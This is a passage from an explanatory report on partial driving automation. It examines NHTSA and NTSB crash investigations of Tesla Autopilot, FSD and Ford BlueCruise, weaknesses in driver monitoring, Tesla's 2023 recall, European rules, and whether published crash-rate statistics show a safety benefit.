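| Test version of FSD in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Not enough data | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated to the crash | 81 | 7 |
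| Total | 956 | 29 |

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation, based its conclusions on the 467 crashes in the first three rows and set aside the other 489. The 13 fatal crashes in the first row killed 14 people.

NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes, all from the more detailed part of the review, to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

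| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond. At 70 mph, the car travels about 157 m in that time. A driver who takes the experimental average of 2.7 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops in about 146 m. Five seconds is therefore just enough for an average driver to stop, and steering or slowing down may take less time.

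Most drivers used little of this time. In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could establish the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. In a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer that an attentive driver could have seen in time. The crash closely resembled the Florida truck crashes.

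NHTSA's closing summary says that an attentive driver would have had enough time to avoid or mitigate all 211 frontal crashes. The published data don't fully support this, because NHTSA reported how long the hazard was visible for only 109 of the crashes, and in eight of those it was less than two seconds. NHTSA argues that prompt action could have made even those eight crashes less severe, which is reasonable but a weaker claim than that the driver could have avoided them.

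The 82% could also arise if most Autopilot drivers pay attention. Suppose drivers face 10,000 hazards that Autopilot fails to handle and are inattentive for only 1% of them. If inattentive drivers hit half of their 100 hazards and attentive drivers hit one in 1,000 of the other 9,900, the inattentive drivers would have 50 crashes and the attentive drivers about ten. Inattentive drivers would then account for 83% of the crashes, although drivers were paying attention for 99% of the hazards.

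The review does not compare these crashes with similar ones in which the driver was steering, so it cannot show how much of the inattention Autopilot caused. Drivers who steer manually also hit things they should have seen. A log would show no braking whether the driver was looking at a phone or saw the hazard and waited for the car to stop.

The crash files are still the best evidence that inattention during Autopilot use has had serious consequences. Glance studies cannot establish this. In dozens of cases, a hazard was in plain view for five seconds or more and the car drove into it. NHTSA also found that the drivers crashed even though they had satisfied Tesla's checks that they were engaged.

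## Can the car make its driver pay attention?

A car can make its driver touch the wheel or face the road, but it cannot confirm that the driver is ready to take over. Carmakers rely on two kinds of driver monitoring, which is supposed to detect inattention with sensors and correct it with alerts. One uses a force sensor in the steering to detect the driver's hands, and the other uses a cabin camera to estimate where the driver is looking. Drivers have had fatal crashes while passing one check or the other.

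### What the sensors measure

The steering sensor measures torque, or turning force. A hand resting on one side of the wheel adds a slight twist, which the car counts as a driver holding on. Two hands pulling equally on opposite sides cancel each other out. A careful driver with a light, even grip may therefore get a reminder, while a driver who rests one hand heavily on the wheel and looks at a phone may not.

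NHTSA found this weakness early in its investigation of Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. The Long Tail Pipe's *Tesla Autopilot under US Dept of Transportation scrutiny* (2022) quotes an agency summary covering 11 crashes for which NHTSA had detailed data. All 11 cars had registered hands on the wheel, yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. In the crashes with video, the emergency scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

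A cabin camera gives more direct evidence of attention. Software locates the driver's head and eyes in each image, estimates gaze direction, and assigns it to a zone such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell. But darkness, sunglasses or an obstruction can hide the eyes, and a driver can look at the road without understanding what is happening there.

| What the driver is doing | Force sensor | Cabin camera |
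|---|---|---|
| Watching the road, hands in lap | Warns | Does not warn |
| Reading a phone in the lap, one hand resting on the wheel | Does not warn | Warns |
| Holding the wheel and facing the road, but daydreaming | Does not warn | Does not warn |

Driver monitoring can also miss sleepiness. The camera in Ford's 2022 Mustang Mach-E is designed to detect only distraction, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from unevenness in the driver's steering, but it doesn't work when the automation is steering.

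### How alerts escalate

Most systems start with a mild reminder and escalate to stronger warnings. In the Mach-E's hands-on mode, a message appears after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel. The camera separately triggers a warning when the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. A driver who is looking at the instrument display gets a message there, then a chime three seconds later if they keep looking away. A driver who is looking anywhere else gets both at once. The car then gives a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h or to a complete stop.

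Tesla also locks the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive, and repeated lockouts now lead to a longer suspension.

Timers like these limit how long a driver can look away, but they can't protect against a fast error, because a car can leave its lane in well under five seconds. Shortening the timer would help, but if a chime sounded every time drivers glanced at the speedometer, they would learn to ignore it.

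### Tesla's recall of two million cars

On December 12, 2023, after an NHTSA investigation of more than two years, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on US roads. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of Autosteer. In the same filing, Tesla said it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

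Tesla sent the fix wirelessly as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers did not realise that Autosteer had switched off | Optional setting that makes an accidental steering override switch off cruise control too |
| Drivers could use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks on the approach to traffic controls, such as stop signs |
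| Drivers stopped paying attention as soon as Autopilot was on | Closer monitoring just after it starts |
| Drivers repeatedly ignored alerts | One-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Alerts were easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

The suspension fixed an obvious weakness. George McGee was locked out of Autopilot 23 times in three months, and each time he could restart it within minutes. If every lockout had counted toward a suspension, he would have reached the limit of five in about three weeks and lost Autopilot for the following week. It is unclear whether that would have changed his habits.

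The setting for accidental overrides was also sensible, but Tesla left it off in the cars it recalled. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off again, even while driving.

When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining weak driver engagement with "permissive operating capabilities." NHTSA described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

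Tesla says the driver operates the car and is responsible for using Autopilot properly. EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further* reports that, around the time of the recall, Tesla used its own crash rates to argue that drivers are much safer if it lets them judge for themselves when to use Autopilot. Even if Tesla is right, that is mainly an argument against restricting Autopilot to certain roads. It does not address NHTSA's finding that drivers who met Tesla's attention checks still drove into things that had been in plain view.

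### Twenty crashes after the update

NHTSA opened a new inquiry on April 25, 2024, to find out whether the recall had worked. It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software. In nine, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In six, the car lost grip on a slippery road, and in five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries in any of them.

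The mix of crash types had hardly changed. Of the 20 crashes, 45% were frontal, 30% happened on slippery roads and 25% involved accidental overrides. Among the 467 crashes of these types in NHTSA's earlier review, the shares were 45%, 31% and 24%. Twenty crashes are too few to prove much, but there is no sign that the update worked better against one type than the others. In the five override crashes, cruise control had stayed on, so those drivers had presumably not turned on the new setting.

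The number of crashes looks more encouraging. There were 216 crashes of these three types in the last year of the earlier review, or 18 a month, and 20 in the four and a half months after the recall began, or between four and five a month. However, NHTSA's second count was preliminary, and many cars did not get the update until weeks or months later. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly miles driven on Autopilot with and without the new software, which would allow a fair comparison.

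NHTSA had other reasons for doubt. Its test centre covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when the warnings began in cars before and after the update. Tesla had already adjusted the sensitivity of the new checks that follow activation. It had also released two updates outside the recall, one to reduce skids on wet roads and another to reduce high-speed crashes in lanes that force a turn. NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had not treated these problems as safety defects too.

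By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure doesn't show whether the update works. As of December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have closed the inquiry or published a result.

### How short glances reset the timer

Two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, show that a camera can also miss a distracted driver. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. The car ahead of the Ford swerved around the Honda, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered, and the collision killed the Honda's driver.

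The Ford's driver had been following navigation directions to a charging station. The monitoring system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | For how long |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

He looked at the road for one second out of five, in three glances. But Ford had programmed the five-second timer to restart whenever the camera detected him looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds. His longest look away lasted 1.6 seconds, so the timer never came close to running out. The system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

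The danger came from the total time he spent looking at the screen. NTSB calculated that he had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. No single glance at the screen was remarkable, as NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices allow glances of up to two seconds. He had also received two alerts for longer lapses, 29 and eight seconds before the crash. Each alert probably got him to look up, since the record shows him glancing at the road afterward, but neither kept him watching it.

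The car was unlikely to make up for his inattention. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, because at long range the software could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual does not mention this, so even a driver who had read all of it could have expected the car to slow down.

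The NTSB gave the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation as the probable cause. It said the car's failure to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane both contributed. The Honda's driver may have stopped there because he was drunk.

### Why a phone could pass as the road

The other crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Mach-E on BlueCruise was doing 72 mph (117 km/h) through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when it hit a stopped Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Prius died. This time the monitoring system recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking toward the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

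A camera image from two seconds before impact shows her with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object. NTSB investigators suspected it was a phone, so they had one of their own men sit in the same model of car and look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road. The system classed his gaze as "Front Windshield" every time.

Ford's camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it captures the driver's eyes but not everything in front of them. The eyes point in nearly the same direction whether they are focused on a phone half a metre away or on the road behind it. Software that measures only gaze direction cannot tell the two apart.

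Better monitoring might not have prevented this crash. Alcohol had impaired the driver, cannabis may have impaired her further, and she was going 27 mph over the limit. The NTSB's narrower finding about the camera, that the system would have let her use the phone without an alert, is well supported.

The board recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2 driving, and it asked Ford to make the same changes in its new models. The systems should:

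- warn about short glances that add up over time;
- distinguish a real look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it;
- time their alerts to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible.

NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write performance standards by itself. It had presented early research results by November, but had not proposed a rule when the NTSB published its findings.

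### Ratings and rules

Europe already has stricter tests. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires eye tracking for its top scores. The NTSB compared the cars in the two crashes with Euro NCAP's criteria.

| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Unbroken look away before an alert | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Ignored | Detected at 10 s in any 30 s |
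| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held in front of the road | Not detected | Must be detected in set positions |

The San Antonio driver would have failed the test for repeated glances because he looked away from the road for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds. None of his last three looks at the road would have reset the count. An extra alert might have saved the Honda's driver, or it might have prompted only one more short glance at the road.

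The longer reset also reduces how much time a driver can spend looking away without an alert. Under Ford's rule, that could in theory be about 96% of the time, while Euro NCAP's would require them to watch the road for about two thirds of any half-minute. Drivers adapt to whatever rule the car applies, so it matters a great deal whether following it requires them to look at the road.

A carmaker can sell a car that does badly in Euro NCAP's tests, but the European Union legally requires distraction warnings. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to every new car since July 2026, and the warnings must work during manual driving too. UN Regulation No. 171 covers "driver control assistance systems," roughly what engineers call Level 2. To be approved under it, a system must monitor the driver, escalate its warnings, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. The United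 States does not apply UN vehicle regulations and has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring.

Outsiders cannot always judge how well the monitoring works, even after regulators approve a system. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Europe approved FSD based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed.

In the United States, the IIHS began rating the safeguards on partial automation in March 2024. Its tests overlap with Euro NCAP's, including one with a driver holding a phone-sized object, but they also examine how easily a driver could fool the hands-on check. In the first round, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including Autopilot, FSD and BlueCruise. It rated only one, from Lexus, acceptable, and none good. The Teslas ran software from before the recall, so their scores do not show whether the recall improved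 the safeguards. The ratings also cover the design of the safeguards, which is easier to measure than their effect on crashes.

### Do alerts change what drivers do?

Alerts change drivers' behaviour, but often only enough to stop the alert. In a study by Mueller and colleagues, new Tesla drivers learned to avoid the more insistent warnings but held the wheel less around the milder ones. A carmaker that counted only the insistent warnings would have seen an improvement.

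More noticeable alerts do not guarantee that drivers will pay attention either. In Reagan and colleagues' study, the drivers who had Volvo's more noticeable warnings were the most distracted. Differences in recruitment and training may explain why, but the new warnings did not solve the problem.

A driver-monitoring system's alerts can get drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but that doesn't always prevent a crash. In the test-track experiments, some drivers who were doing both still crashed because they expected the car to act. Convincing drivers that the car might fail is harder, especially when it rarely does.

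### Tesla's looser alerts in FSD

In May 2025, however, Tesla confirmed that FSD version 13.2.9 monitored drivers less strictly, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Confirms Reduced Driver Monitoring on FSD v13.2.9*. Owners had complained that glancing at the screen to change a song triggered a warning. If they kept looking, they risked a strike, and enough strikes led to a suspension. Many therefore switched FSD off, typed in their destination while driving manually, and switched it on again.

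That complaint is fair. A driver who types while steering is probably in more danger than one who types while the car steers, and an alert that causes drivers to type while steering defeats its purpose. This supports a more tolerant rule for short glances at the screen, but not for longer ones.

Elon Musk went further at Tesla's shareholder meeting on November 6, 2025, where he said the company was "almost comfortable allowing people to text and drive," according to Storyboard18. He called it "kind of the killer app" for FSD, as quoted in EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025). A month later, someone on X asked him whether FSD version 14.2.1 allowed texting while driving. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," according to Electrek.

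Musk did not explain which traffic conditions he meant. Longport's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving’s ability to let you text and drive* describes a road test in which the car let the driver use a phone without any alert in some conditions, but warned him to pay attention in heavy congestion. This was a single informal test, but the result matches what Musk had described.

Texting at the wheel is illegal in every US state except Montana, and Fortune (2025) notes that Tesla's own Model Y manual tells drivers not to use a phone with Autopilot on. The chief executive nevertheless said that the car allowed phone use. At the time, drivers remained responsible for any crash and, according to EVXL, could still be suspended from FSD after five strikes.

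Many of the errors that matter on unmarked roads and at exits can happen without any traffic. Relaxing the alerts in light traffic makes sense if the main danger is hitting another car, but it could leave drivers less prepared for these errors. The road was empty when FSD steered Fred Lambert toward a ditch in Quebec, so a rule based on traffic could have allowed him to read a message at that moment. Lambert was watching and grabbed the wheel, but a driver who was texting might not have looked up before the car reached the ditch.

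### What regulators have done about it

In July 2023, NHTSA learned of an Autopilot setting that let drivers go for extended periods without a prompt to hold the wheel. It demanded data from Tesla and threatened fines of up to $26,315 a day, CarExpert reported.

On September 10, 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News report that had found 43 videos of people apparently asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. He asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the camera obstructed or the driver wearing sunglasses or a hat. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), neither NHTSA nor Tesla immediately responded to requests for comment. Tesla has always said that both Autopilot and FSD require a "fully attentive" driver.

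Forty-three videos can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is. Most sleeping drivers are never filmed, and some of the people in the videos may have been pretending. The videos also often don't show which system was on or whether the car had a cabin camera. Still, if even a few of the videos are genuine, the monitoring let someone sleep long enough for a stranger to pull alongside and film it. Such reports were still appearing in November, when *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) described dozens of cases in the United States and Canada.

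Tesla has loosened its alerts in FSD, the system that drives best and gives its drivers the most reason to look away. NHTSA's open investigations do not focus on that change. The recall inquiry is about driver attention, but it covers Autopilot and explicitly excludes FSD. The two large FSD investigations are mainly about poor visibility and traffic violations.

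## Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Nobody has yet shown convincingly that partial automation reduces crashes. Automatic emergency braking does, but studies of older Nissans and BMWs found no clear further benefit from a system that also steers. Tesla reports far fewer serious crashes per mile with FSD than with manual driving. Part of that gap comes from people using FSD on safer roads, and Tesla has not published the data that would show how much of the rest is due to FSD.

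Arguments about safety often confuse three comparisons. The first compares cars that brake automatically in an emergency with cars that don't. The second covers only cars with emergency braking, and compares the crash rates of those that can also steer continuously with the rates of those that can't. The third compares supervising Autopilot with driving the same road unaided, and is the one an owner needs when deciding whether to switch the system on.

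### Emergency braking

There is strong evidence that automatic emergency braking reduces rear-end crashes. *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) compared police-reported crashes of 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with different equipment. On freeways and similar roads, Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 51% less often than Rogues without them (95% confidence interval 29% to 64%). Studies of vehicles from several US carmakers found reductions of 49% to 50%. Lane departure prevention, which briefly steers a drifting car back into its lane, has a smaller effect, with US studies finding 7% to 12% fewer crashes of the relevant types.

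Modern Teslas have both features even when the driver is steering. So comparing a Tesla on FSD with an old car that has neither feature credits FSD with preventing crashes that emergency braking prevented.

### Adding automated steering

Cicchino then tested whether partial automation reduced crashes further. The study covered crashes in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022 and used odometer readings to estimate how far the cars had travelled. It adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's age and sex. The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the relevant crash-avoidance features. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

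| Cars and type of crash | Freeways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan Rogue, hitting the vehicle ahead | 26% fewer (0% to 45% fewer) | 43% fewer (20% to 59% fewer) |
| Nissan Rogue, leaving the lane | 25% fewer (0% to 44% fewer) | 31% fewer (7% to 49% fewer) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

Something other than automated steering probably contributed to the Rogue's good freeway results. The last column shows that Rogues with the system did at least as well on local roads, where drivers seldom use such systems and where, below 37 mph, Nissan's works only when the car is following another vehicle. People who bought those Rogues may have been more careful drivers. Better headlights may also have helped, because the difference in lane departures was largest in the dark.

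The odometer readings did not separate freeway miles from other miles. If people who chose the system did more of their driving on freeways, that alone would reduce their crashes on slow roads, and the study would understate the system's benefit on freeways. Cicchino acknowledges this problem but had no data to resolve it.

The study's data also did not show whether the automation was on when a car crashed. In a study of Super Cruise, owners who used the system had it on for an average of 40% of the miles where it was available. If a system prevents a quarter of crashes while it is on, and drivers use it for 40% of their miles, total crashes fall by only about 10%. The BMW result is compatible with a benefit of that size or with a modest increase in crashes.

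Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, gets its data from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States, according to Work Truck. HLDI at first concluded from just under 9,000 insured vehicle years that Nissan's system was preventing crashes, but IIHS (2020) cautioned that the result was not statistically significant.

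With more data, HLDI found in 2021 that Rogues with emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that neither adaptive cruise control nor partial automation reduced them further. BMWs with emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer, with no further reduction from automated steering. The larger reduction may not be due to adaptive cruise control, because BMWs with that feature also had emergency braking that worked at higher speeds.

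Claims data are an imprecise measure of whether partial automation reduces crashes, because they don't record the type of road and include many bumps in car parks, which no highway system could prevent. A study of GM cars avoided these problems by looking only at rear-end and lane-departure crashes on limited-access highways. According to Cicchino, it found no meaningful difference between cars with and without Super Cruise.

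Even a perfect highway automation system could prevent only a small share of crashes. In 2021, 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstate highways. If drivers used such a system half the time, it could prevent about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of those. IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" when IIHS (2024) announced the results.

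That fairly describes the systems in these studies, but they were early designs in cars from 2013 to 2019. FSD also drives on city streets, where most crashes happen, so it could in principle prevent many more.

### Tesla's published crash rates

Tesla regularly publishes how far its cars travel between collisions. In July 2026, its US figures were 5.5 million miles (8.8 million km) per major collision with FSD and 2.2 million miles with manual driving, according to IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026). For minor collisions, the figures were 1.6 million miles with FSD and 717,000 miles with manual driving. The manually driven cars had emergency braking and Tesla's other active safety features.

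Tesla counts a collision as major if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that can fire only once, such as a device that tightens the seatbelt. A collision is minor if no such restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, regardless of who was at fault.

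Tesla also compares FSD with a "U.S. average" of about one major collision every 660,000 miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The two rates count different kinds of crashes, although the comparison makes FSD look about eight times as safe. For the national figure, Tesla counts every vehicle involved in a police-reported crash after which at least one car had to be towed. That includes cars towed with their airbags intact, which Tesla would not count as major collisions for FSD.

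The average American car is also more than 12 years old. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, points to a comparison in the November 2025 edition of Tesla's figures. Away from highways, Teslas built before 2014 travelled 776,000 miles per major collision, while the supposed national average was 505,000, so their crash rate was 35% lower. These Teslas have no active safety features, so differences in drivers, places or ways of counting must explain the gap.

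Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct one. It is much better than the others because the same sensors count the crashes in both groups.

### How the mix of roads can reverse a result

Even within one fleet, an overall crash rate can mislead, because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets and drivers use automation mostly on highways. For example, assistance could make driving 20% more dangerous on every type of road and still show a lower overall crash rate than manual driving.

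| Invented figures | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million miles on highways | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Crashes per million miles in cities | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Share of miles on highways | 30% | 90% |
| Crashes per million miles overall | 3.1 | 1.56 |

The overall rates are averages weighted by distance:

Unaided: 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.1

Assisted: 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 1.56

Assisted driving appears to be twice as safe as unaided driving, even though switching the system on makes a driver more likely to crash. A fair comparison applies the same mix of roads to both. If 30% of the assisted miles were on highways, the assisted crash rate would be 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.7 × 4.8 = 3.72, which is 20% higher than the rate for unaided driving.

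Tesla's older Autopilot statistics have this flaw. For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash every 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one every 993,000 miles without it, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. Noah Goodall, a transportation researcher, adjusted earlier Autopilot figures for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller gap between the two crash rates than Tesla had reported, according to Cicchino.

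Tesla has published FSD data detailed enough to make the adjustment. The company compiled the data to support its application for European approval, and the Dutch vehicle authority helped audit it. The table gives major collisions per million miles in North America from January to October 2025.

| Type of road | Manual, with active safety | FSD | Difference | Share of manual miles | Share of FSD miles |
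|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | −45% | 46% | 63% |
| Other main road | 0.459 | 0.144 | −69% | 10% | 11% |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | −50% | 33% | 22% |
| Local street | 0.999 | 0.597 | −40% | 11% | 4% |

Across all roads, the crash rate with FSD is 61% lower than with manual driving. It would be 48% lower if FSD drivers had used the same mix of roads as manual drivers, so the mix explains only part of Tesla's headline advantage. Unlike in the invented example, FSD has the lower rate on every type of road. There were also enough collisions to rule out chance. On highways, where FSD had 142 major collisions, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 34% to 54%.

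### What could explain the rest

FSD may prevent nearly half of these crashes. But the comparison divides driving into only four road types, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, some of the most dangerous miles are counted as manual driving, which makes FSD look safer by comparison.

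The cars differ too. Tesla counted FSD miles only in cars with Hardware 4, its newer computer, but doesn't mention this limit for the manually driven cars, which probably include many older ones. Newer Teslas may have better cameras and emergency braking, which would help their drivers avoid crashes even with FSD off.

The drivers being compared also differ. Young drivers crash more often than middle-aged ones, and people who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more cautious than other Tesla owners. Cicchino's study adjusts for drivers' age, but Tesla's comparison does not. Tesla's comparison also has no separate category for FSD users driving manually, so nobody can check whether they crash less than other owners when the system is off.

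If FSD gets into difficulty, the driver takes over, and the car leaves the road six seconds later, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving under its five-second rule. Yet drivers in a simulator needed about eight seconds after taking over for their steering to settle. Koopman argues that the federal window of 30 seconds would catch more crashes that FSD helped to cause.

He is probably right, but Tesla counted 382 major collisions with FSD, and about 360 more would have to be missing from that count to erase the 48% advantage. The five-second rule can also count a crash against FSD when a driver takes over unnecessarily and then makes a mistake.

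Koopman also objects that a violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it to Tesla. This is a serious problem when comparing Tesla's data with national statistics, which come from the police. It matters less when comparing Autopilot with manual driving in Teslas, because the same equipment can fail in both cases.

None of these explanations obviously accounts for FSD's gap alone, but together they might. The Rogues with partial automation had 43% fewer rear-end crashes on slow roads, where their drivers hardly used it. A gap almost as large as FSD's can therefore appear between two groups of similar cars for reasons unrelated to the automation. Tesla's results are encouraging evidence about FSD with a driver supervising it, but they don't measure how much safer an owner becomes by switching it on, and they don't cover basic Autopilot.

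The European data include too few crashes to give a precise estimate of FSD's safety. By late July 2026, customers in five EU countries had driven FSD 41.9 million km on highways without a major collision and 23.8 million km on other roads with six collisions, according to IT之家. Tesla calculated that FSD was 2.8 times as safe as manual driving on those other roads. Allowing only for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7.6.

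Tesla's European engineers had earlier driven 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla blamed on FSD. Ordinary American Tesla drivers would average 0.4 major collisions over that distance, so having none was the most likely outcome even if FSD was no safer than those drivers.

### What carmakers must report

Federal crash reports are the main public check on the companies' own statistics. In 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. IIHS (2026) describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation.

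According to NHTSA, companies must report such a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. NTSB's March 2026 report also lists a vehicle being towed away, but NHTSA's current summary includes that condition only for more highly automated vehicles. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report any of these crashes. Previously, they had one day for the most serious. NHTSA says the amended order also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash.

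Tesla can report only the crashes it knows about. Its cars send crash data automatically, but NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives this data when an airbag or similar device has deployed, and only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. To send the data, the car also needs a mobile signal and an antenna that still works after the impact. In its review of 956 crashes, NHTSA found that Tesla's automatic system had missed some that happened with Autopilot on.

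Other companies know even less about their cars' crashes. According to NHTSA, many cars with Level 2 systems can record or transmit little about a crash, and the maker may never hear of it unless the owner gets in touch. Ford learned of the fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later. It learned of the one in Philadelphia after a month, when NTSB investigators called, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

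Ford filed 35 reports of Level 2 crashes between July 2021 and December 2025. It named automatic data as the source for only two, and according to the description of one of those, the driver had reported the crash. The NTSB concluded that the federal data are probably incomplete.

These gaps distort comparisons between companies. Tesla has filed thousands of reports, partly because it has many cars on the road and drivers use its systems heavily, but also because its cars automatically send it crash data. A company whose cars don't do this could file far fewer reports even if its system were worse.

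### The record month

Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hit record 207 in a single month* (2026) reports that Tesla logged more Level 2 crashes in May 2026 than in any earlier month. Tesla logged 826 in the first half of 2026, up from 476 in the first half of 2025. Electrek counted the crashes in NHTSA's public files after merging old and new releases and removing duplicates.

Another count of the federal data supports the trend. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found 950 crashes with airbag deployments from January to September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier. Late reports raised May's record total by 139, but that record may not have lasted, since Electrek was describing new records every month by September.

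The rise in reported crashes is therefore real, but it does not show that the systems have become more dangerous. NHTSA warns that its data are not adjusted for how many cars a company has on the road or how far they travel. According to Tesla's own figures, major collisions with FSD rose from 106 in the first ten months of 2024 to 382 in the same period of 2025. But the distance driven on FSD grew from 422 million to 1.91 billion miles, so the collision rate fell by about 20%, from 0.25 to 0.20 per million miles.

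Motorhead's crash counts do not fully support its headline. But Motorhead does point out that the share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026, and any calculation has to account for this change. At Tesla's 2025 crash rates, the shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before on each type of road.

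Outsiders can't do the full calculation for 2026. Tesla asks NHTSA to withhold the software version and the description of what happened in nearly every report, so the public files don't distinguish Autopilot crashes from FSD crashes. Tesla also doesn't publish independently checked mileage for the two systems. Reported crashes rose by 73% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If mileage on Autopilot and FSD grew by more than that, reported crashes per mile fell, even though the first half of 2026 included the record month.
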